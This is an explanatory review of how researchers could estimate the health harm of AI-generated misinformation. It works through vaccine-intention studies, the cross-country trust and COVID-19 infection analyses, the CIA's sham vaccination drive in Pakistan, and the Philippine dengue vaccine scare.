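# Measuring How AI-Generated Misinformation Affects Trust and Population Health

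## What has to be measured

Anyone with a phone can now use generative AI to produce text, images, audio and video, and some people use it to make false claims about vaccines, medicines and disease. False health claims are much older than the technology, so the question for public health is how many more people fall ill or die if AI makes these claims more common or more convincing. No study has measured this directly. Researchers have measured some of the steps between a claim and a death, and any estimate of the total effect has to combine those measurements.

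Misinformation is any false or misleading claim, whether or not the person spreading it knows that. Disinformation is misinformation spread on purpose to deceive. Rune, Devonald and Keech (2026), in *Have you done your research?*, a study of Australians during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, use "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people spread by accident. The wider sense better suits a question about harm, because a false claim can put a reader off a vaccine whatever its author knew. Whether a claim counts as false can also change over time. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, judge a claim against the best evidence available at the time.

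Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video made wholly or largely by AI. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Neither is necessarily misinformation. A hospital may train nurses with a synthetic patient, and a deepfake of a doctor may give correct advice, though the doctor's endorsement is still fake.

### Two routes to harm

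In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman named Rosa sees a video in October in which a man in a white coat says that this winter's flu vaccine causes strokes. She half believes him, misses her vaccination appointment, catches flu in January and dies of pneumonia.

Exposure, meaning how many people see a piece of content and how often, is in principle the easiest part to count. The platform that showed Rosa the video has a log of this, but outsiders seldom get those logs, and a public view count doesn't show who watched. Conversations with chatbots are even harder to trace. Baydili and colleagues describe a survey of 400 cancer patients and relatives in which 24% had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69% of those users had not told their doctors.

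Researchers can find out what Rosa believes only by asking her. A survey can do that, and an experiment can also estimate a persuasive effect, the average change in belief or intention caused by seeing a piece of content once. Rosa may have seen the stroke claim thirty times by January, and an experiment with a single viewing doesn't measure the effect of thirty.

Rosa's vaccination record shows that she missed the dose but not why. Vaccine hesitancy, the delay or refusal of an available vaccine, leaves the same blank in the record as a forgotten appointment or a missed bus. Her death certificate lists pneumonia, and perhaps influenza, but not the video. Nobody could be sure that the vaccine would have saved her either, because it lowers the risk of death without removing it. So even with every record, nobody could prove that the video killed her. Researchers can only hope to estimate how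 many more people like her die when such videos circulate than when they do not.

People can also be harmed by disbelieving something true. Tomas, also invented, has read many warnings about deepfakes. When his city's health officer posts a video asking residents to boil their tap water, Tomas thinks the video is fake and drinks from the tap. Within a week he is in hospital, although nobody told him anything false about the water. If the water company then dismissed a genuine recording of its engineers as AI-made, it would benefit from the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by falsely calling true evidence fake.

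Researchers could establish that the notice reached Tomas's phone, ask him whether he thought it was genuine, and count the hospital admissions. But they can't observe how he would have responded if he had never heard of deepfakes. His wariness built up over years, so there is no clear starting point for a before-and-after comparison.

Studies in this field often measure discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. This measure can miss a general loss of trust. Suppose people rate the credibility of true claims at 70 out of 100 on average and false claims at 30, so discernment is 40. After a wave of news about fakes, the ratings drop to 55 and 15. Discernment is still 40, but people now put less trust in true advice that would protect them.

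To measure slower damage, researchers fall back on two survey measures. Trust in government is how much confidence people report in their national government, and interpersonal trust is the share of people who say most people can be trusted. Neither question mentions AI, and a fall in either measure has many possible causes. Baydili and colleagues add that the direction of causation is uncertain, because exposure to falsehoods may deepen distrust of health institutions, but people who already distrust them may also look for other sources.

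### The methods

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who receives a treatment. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 93,354 patients of a Californian health system, most of whom got a text message reminding them to book a COVID-19 vaccine. Of the patients who got no reminder, 13.89% had a first dose within the system in the next four weeks. The reminder raised that rate by 3.57 percentage points, which is a 26% increase relative to 13.89%. Readers who confuse the two measures can mistake a small effect for a large one.

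No ethics board would approve a trial that exposed half a city to vaccine misinformation and compared death rates, so much of the evidence comes from observing what people already do. Rune and colleagues surveyed 405 Australians in 2021 and reached 190 of them again about seven months later. Those who relied more on social media for vaccine information were slightly less likely to have had, or booked, a dose. The correlation was −0.15, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one. Its 95% uncertainty interval ran from −0.29 to −0.01, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest link to practically none. That interval reflects only sampling error, and does not account for the fact that people who returned for the second survey had been keener on vaccination from the start than those who didn't.

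The link between turning to social media and skipping the vaccine could come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both. Distrust of doctors, for example, could lead people to do both, and the correlation would then appear even if no post ever changed anyone's mind. It is reasonable to suspect this here, since trust in one's own general practitioner had a much stronger correlation with vaccination, at 0.56.

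Comparisons between countries relate one national figure, such as trust in government, to another, such as the infection rate. They use data on actual illness, which experiments on misinformation almost never do. But countries differ in age, wealth, hospital care and how thoroughly they count cases. Any of these differences may confound the comparison, though statisticians can adjust for the ones they have measured.

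A natural experiment is a real event that affects some groups and not others, so comparing them can show what the event caused. One example is the disclosure that the CIA had run a fake vaccination drive in Pakistan. The event takes the place of random assignment, and the comparison is valid only if the groups would have changed in the same way without it.

A simulation model computes what would happen under stated assumptions. The modeller specifies how an infection spreads and how many people have been vaccinated, runs the calculation with and without the misinformation, and takes the difference in deaths. Unlike simple multiplication, a model can account for the protection Rosa's vaccine might also have given her neighbours. But errors in the inputs carry through to the result. Any estimate of deaths from AI-made vaccine misinformation needs at least four inputs: how many people see it,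 how much it changes their views, how often a changed view leads to a missed dose, and how dangerous a missed dose is. If each input could be twice or half its true value, the estimate could be up to sixteen times too high or too low.

### Intention and behaviour

The third input deserves suspicion because few studies measure it. Vaccination intention is what people say they will do about a vaccine, rather than whether they get it, and it is cheap to collect. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake* reviewed 39 studies, of which 32 measured intention and only 7 measured behaviour.

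In *Discrimination of a single-item scale to measure intention*, Sim, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked 1,119 British adults in January 2021 to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to have a COVID-19 vaccine, then asked them in October whether they had. All 682 people who had answered 10 reported a dose, as did 54 of the 63 who had answered 5 (86%) and 14 of the 47 who had answered 0 (30%). Of everyone who had answered 7 or lower, 69% did. If these figures carried over to persuasion, a falsehood that moved someone from 10 to 5 would cut their chance of vaccination by only about 14 percentage points. This is a rough guide, because the figures compare different people rather than the same people before and after seeing a falsehood.

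In Poland, too, many people who had been unwilling or undecided about the vaccine eventually got it, according to *Declared Intention (Not) to Be Vaccinated against COVID-19, and Actual Behavior* (Maciuszek, Polak and Stasiuk, 2022), which followed 918 adults from February to August 2021. In a similar study, *Declared Intention to Vaccinate against COVID-19 and Actual Vaccination*, 96.5% of the willing, 56% of the undecided and 22% of the unwilling were vaccinated.

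These surveys took place during enormous public campaigns, and in other circumstances intentions can overstate vaccination. *Pre-pandemic mental and physical health as predictors of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* cites a small study from Hong Kong during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, in which fewer than 10% of the people who had committed to a vaccine reported having it two months later. Among American adults at high risk from seasonal flu, about half of those who intended to have the vaccine did so within five months. The number of vaccinations lost for each lost intention seems to depend on the disease, the year and how strongly the authorities promote the vaccine.

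An intervention can also change people's survey answers without changing their behaviour. Some of the reminders that Dai and colleagues sent linked to a two-minute video correcting common misconceptions. Online volunteers who watched it reported slightly more interest in the vaccine, but there was no sign that it raised vaccinations among the patients, possibly because fewer than 21% of them chose to watch. Wording that told patients to "claim your dose" raised vaccinations by about one percentage point but had no detectable effect on stated intentions.

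Social media experiments reach far more people but usually measure a step toward the health behavior rather than the behavior itself. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (Çat, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested vaccination messages in Facebook advertisements that reached nearly 15 million people in six countries. It measured clicks through to a government sign-up site. No message beat the placebo advertisement in every country.

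### What AI could change

AI could change this picture in four ways. Most obviously, it could increase the volume of misinformation. Baydili and colleagues describe a test in which Menz and colleagues used a public language model to write 102 disinformation articles about vaccines and e-cigarettes, totaling more than 17,000 words, in 65 minutes. AI could also lower the cost, allowing more people to take part, since a swindler selling supplements no longer needs a copywriter, an actor or a translator. It could make misinformation more realistic, with fluent medical prose, invented citations, and faces and voices that pass for a real doctor's. Finally, it could tailor misinformation to each person. Nan (2026) points out in *Generative AI and health misinformation* that a chatbot can fit its explanation to a user's worries and level of knowledge during the conversation, whereas an ordinary false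 post is the same for everybody.

Volume and cost mainly affect exposure. Realism and tailoring affect persuasion, and realism also adds to the kind of doubt that put Tomas in hospital. In each case, demonstrating a capability does not establish its effect. Most of those 102 articles would find no readers if published, and Baydili and colleagues note that a model's ability to tailor a message doesn't show that the tailored message persuades better.

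The effect of AI is the difference between what people see and do now and what they would have seen and done without it. Suppose Rosa used to scroll past ten false health posts a week, all written by people, and now scrolls past ten, six of them written by AI. AI wrote 60% of the false posts she sees but has not increased their number. It would harm her only if she now saw more than ten, or if the ten were more convincing than the old ones. Similarly, in the trial by Dai and colleagues, some of the extra patients vaccinated within the health system after a reminder would apparently have been vaccinated elsewhere without it. The reminder raised vaccinations within the system by 3.57 percentage points, but the gain was 2.1 points when the researchers counted doses that patients received anywhere.

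The difference could be negative. Some people who ask a chatbot about a vaccine would otherwise have ended up reading a website full of falsehoods. Nan also reviews early experiments in which conversations with chatbots weakened false beliefs.

### What the research has covered

In *Generative AI and health misinformation*, Saeidnia, Jahani and colleagues (2026) searched ten databases and collections for empirical studies published between January 2023 and August 2025 and included 15. They compared the studies on the production, spread and mitigation of misinformation. They concluded that AI substantially increases how much health disinformation people can produce, how fast they can produce it and how credible it seems. Readers often cannot tell AI-written falsehoods from human ones. Their willingness to share a claim is also only loosely related to whether they think it is accurate, so a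 survey of belief is a poor guide to how far a claim will spread.

There is less evidence on mitigation. Automatic detectors perform poorly on AI-generated content. Labels can make a false claim seem less accurate, though the effect depends on context. Other tools include prebunking, which warns people before they see a false claim, and debunking, which corrects it afterwards. Saeidnia and colleagues call for testing these measures in real conditions. Because of their cut-off date, none of the 15 studies used models from 2026.

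Illness and death are not among their headings, and other reviews suggest why. Park and Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and misinformation*, found 24 empirical studies on misinformation of every kind and included impact as a category. Of the ten key health studies Nan picked out, five concerned what models can be made to produce and two concerned impact. One of those two examined how well people judge AI health information, and the other examined how well a chatbot handled self-diagnosis.

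A review by Baydili and colleagues, published at the end of October 2026, found no direct evidence linking wrong AI advice to delayed treatment, misuse of medicines, hospital admission or death. They searched only two databases and did not screen systematically, so they may have missed relevant studies. They call for studies that follow people over time and link what those people saw online to their health records, and for natural experiments where ethics permit.

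## Trust and COVID-19 infections in 177 countries

COVID-19 spread much further in some countries than in others, and wealth and good hospitals did not reliably protect countries from it. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) found that trust was one of the few national characteristics associated with low infection rates in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. Their paper is the obvious source for a number linking lost trust to illness.

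The infection figures are estimates, because most infected people never took a test. The researchers got them from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington. The institute calculated infections from deaths, hospital patients and reported cases, using surveys that tested people's blood for antibodies to judge how many infections each of these represented. It estimated 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide over those 21 months, with national figures ranging from 1 per 1,000 in China to 988 in Afghanistan.

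### Making the countries comparable

Some countries had a harder time limiting infections for reasons unrelated to trust, so the researchers first adjusted for as many of these as they could. They used regression, which fits a formula that predicts one quantity from others. One regression related infections to the seasonal risk of pneumonia. Another related them to income per person, population density, the share of people living below 100 metres, and the number of local bat species that carry related coronaviruses. The researchers used the number of bat species as a stand-in for past exposure to such viruses, which might have left some people partly immune.

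The researchers used these formulas to calculate the infection rate each country would have had if it matched the world average on every factor. Denmark's rate rose from 102 to 166 per 1,000 people, and the United States' rate rose from 328 to 545. This is partly because rich countries tended to have fewer infections, and the adjustment removes that advantage. The five factors together accounted for about 16% of the variation between countries, with altitude (5.4%) and income (4.2%) contributing most.

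### Testing 28 indicators

Bollyky and colleagues then compared the adjusted infection rates with 28 indicators that a government could in principle influence. Twelve were scores for pandemic preparedness, seven described health-care capacity, and nine covered government and society, including trust in government and interpersonal trust. They tested each indicator separately because many were correlated and some had large gaps in the data.

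Testing so many indicators makes false positives likely. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. By that standard, 28 indicators with no real connection to infections would yield one or two significant results on average. Bollyky and colleagues therefore divided 0.05 by 28 and accepted only results with p-values below 0.0018.

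Both kinds of trust passed, and so did low government corruption. Trust in government explained 7.4% of the variation in infection rates, and interpersonal trust explained 16.5%. Explaining 16.5% of the variation means that predicting each country's rate from its level of trust reduces the total squared error by 16.5%, compared with giving every country the average rate. Interpersonal trust alone explained about as much of the variation as all five background factors combined.

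No preparedness score had a significant link with infections, including the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries on their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks, and the World Health Organization's equivalent. Hospital beds, health spending, income inequality and democracy showed no helpful link either. Trust in science, the indicator that seems closest to health misinformation, also showed no helpful link. The researchers measured it as the share of people who said in a 2018 survey that they trusted science "a lot".

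The paper reports that 60.6% of the variation was unexplained, but the true share is probably higher. That figure is roughly 100% minus the sum of the separate percentages, which treats trust in government and interpersonal trust as unrelated. If people who trust one another also tend to trust their government, the 7.4% and the 16.5% partly count the same variation twice.

### How trust might keep infections down

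Trust can slow a virus only by changing what people do, so the researchers looked at vaccination and at staying home. They measured vaccination as the share of people with at least one dose by 30 September 2021, and left out poorer countries, where the obstacle was often supply. Coverage was higher where people trusted each other more (p < 0.0001) and where they trusted the government more (p = 0.0060). The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least that strong. The p-value for trust in government would not have met the 0.0018 cutoff that the researchers used for infections.

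The study used smartphone data to measure staying home, taking each country's largest drop in movement at any point in 2020 or 2021. Neither trust in government (p = 0.109) nor interpersonal trust (p = 0.162) was significantly associated with this drop, though low corruption was. The measure is crude, since a country that locked down hard for two weeks could score as well as one whose residents stayed home for months. Trust may also both encourage and discourage staying home. *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* suggests that people who trust their government may rely on it too much and make less effort themselves.

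Vaccination cannot fully explain the link between trust and infections, because the link already appeared in data up to 15 October 2020, before vaccines were widely available. Mask-wearing or isolating when ill might explain it in those months, but Bollyky and colleagues left such behaviour out of their main analysis because they doubted that this kind of comparison could separate cause from effect.

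### The Denmark calculation

The study's best-known figures come from a hypothetical in which every country below the 75th percentile for trust, which the researchers describe as roughly Denmark's level, rose to that level. Their model gave 12.9% fewer infections worldwide for trust in government (95% uncertainty interval 5.7 to 17.8) and 40.3% fewer for interpersonal trust (24.3 to 51.4). The researchers say that both figures hold only if the links between trust and infections are causal.

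The changes involved are very large. In a country where one person in ten trusts others, reaching a benchmark of three in ten would mean tripling interpersonal trust, and it is hard to think of a society that has done this in a few years. The two percentages can't be added, because the researchers calculated each as if the other kind of trust did not matter.

Trust had no significant link with the infection-fatality ratio, the proportion of infected people who die. Age explained 46.7% of the variation in that ratio between countries, far more than any other factor. This study suggests that if trust saved lives, it did so by preventing infections rather than by helping infected people survive.

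### Other explanations

Low interpersonal trust is closely correlated with income inequality and government corruption, and testing each indicator alone cannot separate their effects. Inequality could confound the link between trust and infections, because many people in an unequal country may live in crowded homes, have to work outside the home, and have good reason to distrust strangers and officials. Adjusting for average income helps only a little, since two countries with the same average can distribute income very differently.

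Low infection rates could also have increased trust. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic had begun and may have trusted their government more because it had kept the virus out. The researchers measured trust in government by combining two surveys and filling gaps with statistical estimates, so some countries' scores rest partly on other countries' answers.

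A few countries with very low infection rates may also have too much influence on the results. The researchers used logarithms of infection rates, so the ratio between two countries matters rather than the difference, and ratios can be very large when rates are low. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* puts adjusted infections at 1 per 1,000 people in China, 3 in New Zealand and 7 in Taiwan. Denmark's rate of 166 is about 55 times New Zealand's, while the American rate of 545 is only about three times Denmark's.

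A country with an unusual infection figure strongly affects the fitted line if its trust score is also unusual, and surveys in China regularly record very high confidence in the government. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands that closed their borders early, which might explain their low infection figures even if trust had no effect.

Bollyky and colleagues report that the trust results held up in nearly all of their checks. They tried using only places with antibody surveys, transforming the data differently, and ending the study period before vaccines arrived. They do not list a check that leaves out the countries with the fewest infections.

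A reanalysis in *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid* (Dolan, 2022), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, gives some support to the link between interpersonal trust and fewer infections. Dolan compared the adjusted infection rates for 152 countries with trust scores from a different compilation. He seems to have used plain rates rather than logarithms, because the outliers he worries about are the highest rates (Qatar, Russia and Iraq), not the lowest. On a plain scale, New Zealand is not as far from Denmark as on a logarithmic one. Interpersonal trust was still associated with fewer infections, both alone and when the analysis included trust in government, corruption, inequality and income.

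Trust in government had no significant link with infections in the same tests. Dolan found a significant link only after switching to reported deaths and adjusting for health care, reporting accuracy, population age and infectious disease control. This gives the original finding some support, but a result that depends on the choice of controls deserves less confidence.

### Later comparisons of countries

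da Silva, Novaes and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality*, reused the same adjusted infection rates and got a different answer. They screened a long list of national characteristics and put the promising ones into a stepwise regression, a procedure that adds and drops variables until only significant ones remain. For infections, in 107 countries, four survived: smoking, high body mass index, the prevalence of cancer, and the number of protests and other disturbances related to COVID-19. No measure of trust did.

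This weakens the case for trust but doesn't overturn it, because a stepwise procedure will discard a real cause if a closely related variable predicts slightly better. The procedure also kept smoking and obesity as predictors of infection. It is easier to see how these would make an infection deadlier than how they would spread the virus, so they probably stand in for something else about the countries.

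The same researchers also studied excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Higher public trust in politicians was associated with fewer excess deaths in their 2021 model, but not in their 2020 and 2022 models. The 2021 model also linked more transparent government to more excess deaths. The researchers suggest this may be because open governments publish less flattering figures. Because this method can make transparency look harmful, it is a weak basis for concluding that trust either helps or harms.

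Findings on interpersonal trust and death rates conflict. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, compared mainly advanced countries up to September 2021 and found fewer deaths where people trusted the government and where they trusted each other. Hostility to vaccines played no role in the results. But McGill Newsroom's *Study of 84 countries links social trust and belonging to COVID-19 mortality* describes research on 30-day death rates that found fewer deaths where people trusted public institutions and more where they trusted each other and belonged to groups.

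The timing of the pandemic might explain some of this. People who trust their neighbours may see more of them, which is dangerous before anyone knows a virus is spreading, but they may cooperate better once people know. Min (2020), in *Does social trust slow down or speed up the transmission of COVID-19?*, studied 68 countries up to July 2020 and found that new infections reached their first peak sooner in high-trust countries. Min suggests that cooperation may have brought the wave under control sooner, but that trusting people may also have underrated the risk.

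Lenton, Boulton and Scheffer (2022), in *Resilience of countries to COVID-19 correlated with trust*, measured how quickly cases and deaths fell from their peaks in more than 150 countries. Every country in which over 40% of people said that most people can be trusted brought new cases and deaths down almost completely. Several less trusting countries did too, so high trust does not seem to be necessary.

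Findings also differ on whether trust affects the share of infected people who die. Yuan, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Different roles of interpersonal trust and institutional trust in COVID-19 pandemic control*, studied 44 countries and the 50 American states and found a link between trust in institutions and the case fatality rate. That rate divides deaths by confirmed cases, whereas the infection-fatality ratio in the 177-country study divides them by all estimated infections. A place that tests more people finds more mild cases, so its case fatality rate is lower even if the disease is just as deadly there. The link Yuan and colleagues found may therefore reflect differences in testing.

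The finding that preparedness did not matter has also been challenged, for reasons relevant to trust. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* reports that better-prepared countries recorded their deaths more fully, which made them look worse. After correction for under-reporting and age, a 10% higher score on the Global Health Security Index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths per person in the first 300 days, though the uncertainty interval reached zero.

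Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found lower excess mortality in better-prepared countries, using data from 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. Most of the link disappeared when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, because the preparedness index had largely reflected whether a country was rich or poor. They did not test trust, but its link with infections could weaken in the same way, since trust is also related to how well a country's institutions work. Adjusting for income, as Bollyky and colleagues did, removes only part of the difference between rich and poor countries.

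### Comparisons within one country

Comparing regions of a single country avoids some of these difficulties, since the regions share a national government and a vaccine supply. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Bollyky, Castro and colleagues, 2023) covers the 50 American states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022. After adjustment for age and for illnesses that make COVID-19 more dangerous, Arizona's death rate (581 per 100,000 people) was still about four times Hawaii's (147).

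In the average state, about 40% of residents said they trusted other people. States 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) above that average had a 12.9% lower death rate (95% interval 4.6 to 20.4). The worldwide figure for trust in government is also 12.9%, but this is a coincidence, as the two figures describe different kinds of trust, changes and outcomes. More trusting states also had fewer infections and higher vaccination rates.

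Trust was far from the strongest factor. A rise of one standard deviation in the poverty rate was associated with 23.3% more deaths, and a rise of one standard deviation in access to good health care was associated with 18.6% fewer. States where more people trusted scientists had fewer infections but not fewer deaths. The researchers also tested trust in the federal government, but it is not in their list of factors associated with lower death rates. That may be because Americans tend to trust the government less when the other party holds the presidency, which changed hands during the study.

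As in the study of countries, the researchers tested each factor separately, but this time they used a cutoff of 0.05, which raised the risk of false positives. They warn that poverty, low education, poor access to health care and, to a lesser extent, low interpersonal trust occur together, and they advise treating these as "a package of traits" rather than separate causes. Politics complicates this further, because states with more Republican voters in 2020 had lower interpersonal trust, fewer vaccinations and more deaths. With only 51 places to compare, it is very hard to tell which of these factors caused the harm.

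*Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* makes an even smaller comparison, among the 16 German states. States with more trust in institutions had lower excess mortality in the first year of the pandemic, but their excess mortality then rose more than that of other states, both from the first year to the second and from the second to the third. One possible reason is that states that had protected frail people early on had more frail people who could die later. With so few states, one or two could produce a pattern like this. Still, it shows how much the result can depend on the period studied. The data on 177 countries end in September 2021, before the Omicron variant spread.

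Together, these studies give fair support for a link between interpersonal trust and fewer infections, and weaker support for a link between trust in government and fewer infections. It is still unknown whether trust itself prevented the infections.

### Trust is not a measure of misinformation

None of the 28 indicators measures how many false claims people saw or believed, so neither the 12.9% nor the 40.3% should be read as the share of infections that misinformation caused. Someone could distrust both the government and other people without ever having seen a false claim about a virus, and a person who distrusts a corrupt government may be well informed.

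Misinformation can also raise trust. A government that hides a serious outbreak may keep the trust of people who would stop trusting it if they knew the truth. That country would then have high trust and many infections, which would look like evidence against the value of trust in a comparison of countries.

To estimate how many infections misinformation causes by lowering trust, we would need to know how much false claims lower trust across a whole country, and none of these studies measures that. Suppose, purely for illustration, that false claims account for a tenth of the gap between each country's trust in government and the Danish benchmark. The model would then attribute only one or two percent of infections to them, even if the link between trust and infections were entirely causal. The tenth is a guess, and a different share would change the result.

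Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Social media trust predicts lower COVID-19 vaccination rates and higher excess mortality*, report two multinational studies relating trust in other people, institutions and media to vaccination and excess deaths over two years. Trust in social media was associated with fewer vaccinations and more excess deaths. But the researchers measured trust in the source, not exposure to falsehoods, and people who trust social media may use it to follow their doctor or someone selling bleach as a cure.

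The country data end in 2021 and the American data in July 2022, before chatbots and image generators came into wide use, so any harm they reflect came from older kinds of misinformation. The data also can't show that losing trust makes people refuse vaccines. Evidence for that has to come from natural experiments, such as the exposure of the CIA's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan.

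## Vaccination after the CIA's fake vaccination drive in Pakistan

Pakistan offers better evidence than the comparison of 177 countries on whether people who lose trust go on to refuse vaccines, because a news story in July 2011 suddenly gave parents there a reason to distrust vaccinators. People in some districts were also much more receptive to the story than people in others, so the districts can be compared.

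### The sham drive

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. Before sending troops into an allied country, it wanted to compare DNA from the children in the compound with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to collect samples under cover of a hepatitis B vaccination drive.

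Afridi's team began the drive in March 2011 in a poor part of the city to make it look more authentic, according to a Guardian investigation that Common Dreams (2011) republished. The health workers he hired knew nothing about the espionage. A few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where bin Laden's compound stood. One nurse reportedly got inside, but it is unclear whether she collected any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian exposed the drive on 11 July.

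As far as anyone knows, the vaccine was genuine and safe. The Pakistani Taliban had long told parents that polio drops were a plot to sterilise Muslims, and Islamist groups had also said that vaccines contained pig fat. The Guardian's story supported neither claim, but it showed that a foreign intelligence agency had used a vaccination drive for spying. The Taliban exploited this in sermons, newspapers and illegal radio broadcasts. One Taliban fatwa (a religious edict) in June 2012 warned that "polio agents could also be spies" and cited Afridi as proof.

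Badizadegan and Thompson (2025), in *Collateral damage from violent incidents*, counted 362 violent incidents linked to polio vaccination worldwide between 1998 and 2024. Pakistan accounted for 69% of the deaths and injuries, and the number there rose substantially after the CIA's drive became known.

### Comparing districts and birth cohorts

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated how much the exposure of the fake drive and the propaganda together reduced childhood vaccination. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another, because a vaccine shortage or an economic slump could also have changed national vaccination rates after July 2011.

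As a made-up example, suppose that 50% of children born before the news in a district with few Islamist voters had a polio dose, as did 49% of those born after it. In a district with many Islamist voters, the figures are 40% and 31%. The rate fell by 1 point in the first district and 9 in the second, so the method attributes the extra 8 points to the news and the propaganda. The second district's lower starting rate doesn't affect this estimate.

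The real analysis did this for 110 districts, using each child's date of birth and the district's support for Islamist parties. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so parents of children born after July 2011 decided whether to vaccinate after the news broke, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. The main comparison left out children born in between. For measles, where the first dose is due at nine months, it left out all children born in the year before the news.

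The study measured Islamist support by each district's 2008 vote share for the MMA, a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. The coalition won only 3% of the vote nationally but more than 20% in some districts. Parents in those districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and probably more inclined to believe them.

The vaccination data came from a government household survey and covered 18,795 children aged up to two. For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support (a measure of how much districts typically differ), the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42.0%. Allowing for sampling error, the polio drop could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The share vaccinated against measles fell by 5.4 points from an average of 27.8%, and the share given DPT, the combined vaccine against diphtheria,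 whooping cough and tetanus, fell by 5.4 points from an average of 45.3%. In relative terms, the three shares fell by 12% to 20%. The relative gap between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support was 23% to 39%.

The averages look low because the researchers did not trust parents' memories and counted a dose only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card. Only 3.6% of parents said that their child had had no polio vaccine at all. A child who had received drops on the doorstep but had no record of them on a card counted as unvaccinated, so the fall in recorded doses may overstate the rise in children with no protection.

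The survey also left out the tribal areas on the Afghan border, where the Taliban banned some vaccination drives. *Eradicating polio in Pakistan* cites another survey in which 25% of residents there trusted vaccinators, compared with 61% in areas with little conflict. The true national effect could therefore be larger.

### The assumption and the checks

The comparison is valid only if vaccination would have changed by the same amount in all districts without the news. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether districts were already diverging beforehand. Among children born too early to be affected, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no sign that vaccination in strongly Islamist districts was diverging from vaccination in other districts. They found the same when they added an earlier survey.

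They then adjusted for other differences that might have started to matter around 2011, including mothers' education, access to health care, armed conflict and night-time light seen from satellites, a rough guide to economic activity. The polio estimate stayed between 4.4 and 5.9 points. Adjusting for education lowered it the most.

Vaccinations could also have fallen because vaccinators stopped coming. But official records showed no relative drop in polio drives in Islamist districts, and adjusting for the number of drives made the estimate slightly larger. The main sample also ends with children born in July 2012, when the campaign of killings began. Some parents may have believed in vaccines but feared reprisals if they were seen using them. However, once the researchers accounted for Islamist support, vaccinations did not clearly fall further in districts with more Taliban violence.

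The fall was also about 3 points larger for girls, for both polio and DPT. The Taliban's rumour was about sterilising Muslim children, especially girls, so we would expect a larger fall among girls if parents believed it. A vaccine shortage or missing cards would be unlikely to affect girls more than boys.

It is hard to separate the effect of the true story from that of the propaganda. Mainstream media covered the CIA's drive widely, yet vaccination fell more in districts where people relied less on mainstream media. It also fell more where support for the Taliban was higher and more people got their news from religious leaders. This suggests that the propaganda caused much of the decline, but the survey of media habits dates from 2013, and the events of 2011 may already have changed those habits.

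Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was also associated with 0.83 more polio cases per district per year, an increase of 93% on the average of 0.89. This evidence is weaker than the vaccination result for two reasons. The researchers had case counts only for 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014, and by 2014 attacks on vaccinators had been going on for two years, so some children may have caught polio because vaccinators could not reach them.

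The effect on vaccination was smaller for children born after mid-2012. Around then, vaccinators began working with religious leaders and carrying books and videos that described vaccines as compatible with Islam. The researchers think this may explain the difference, though they did not test it.

### The dengue vaccine scare in the Philippines

A scare in the Philippines several years later also began with something true. In April 2016 the government started giving Dengvaxia, Sanofi Pasteur's new dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren in the regions with the most dengue. In November 2017 the company announced that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in children who had never had the disease. By then more than 830,000 children had received it. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* estimates that 80 to 85% of them had already had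 dengue, which would leave roughly 125,000 to 165,000 at increased risk.

A different government had taken office since the rollout began. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* (Reñosa, Wachinger and colleagues, 2022) describes how some officials blamed their predecessors' corruption for children's deaths, the Public Attorney's office investigated one death with a televised autopsy, and a viral Facebook post called the programme genocide. Brazil, Mexico, El Salvador and Costa Rica had introduced the same vaccine without a comparable outcry, so the medical risk alone doesn't explain the scale of the scare.

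Larson, Hartigan-Go and de Figueiredo (2018), in *Vaccine confidence plummets in the Philippines following dengue vaccine scare*, compared surveys from 2015 and 2018. The share of people who agreed that vaccines are important for children fell from 99.5% to 76.2%, and the share who agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 97.3% to 65.2%. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell further, from 93% to 32%, according to *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Larson works. Many of these people had moved from strong to milder agreement, and parents who mildly agree that vaccines matter may still have their children vaccinated.

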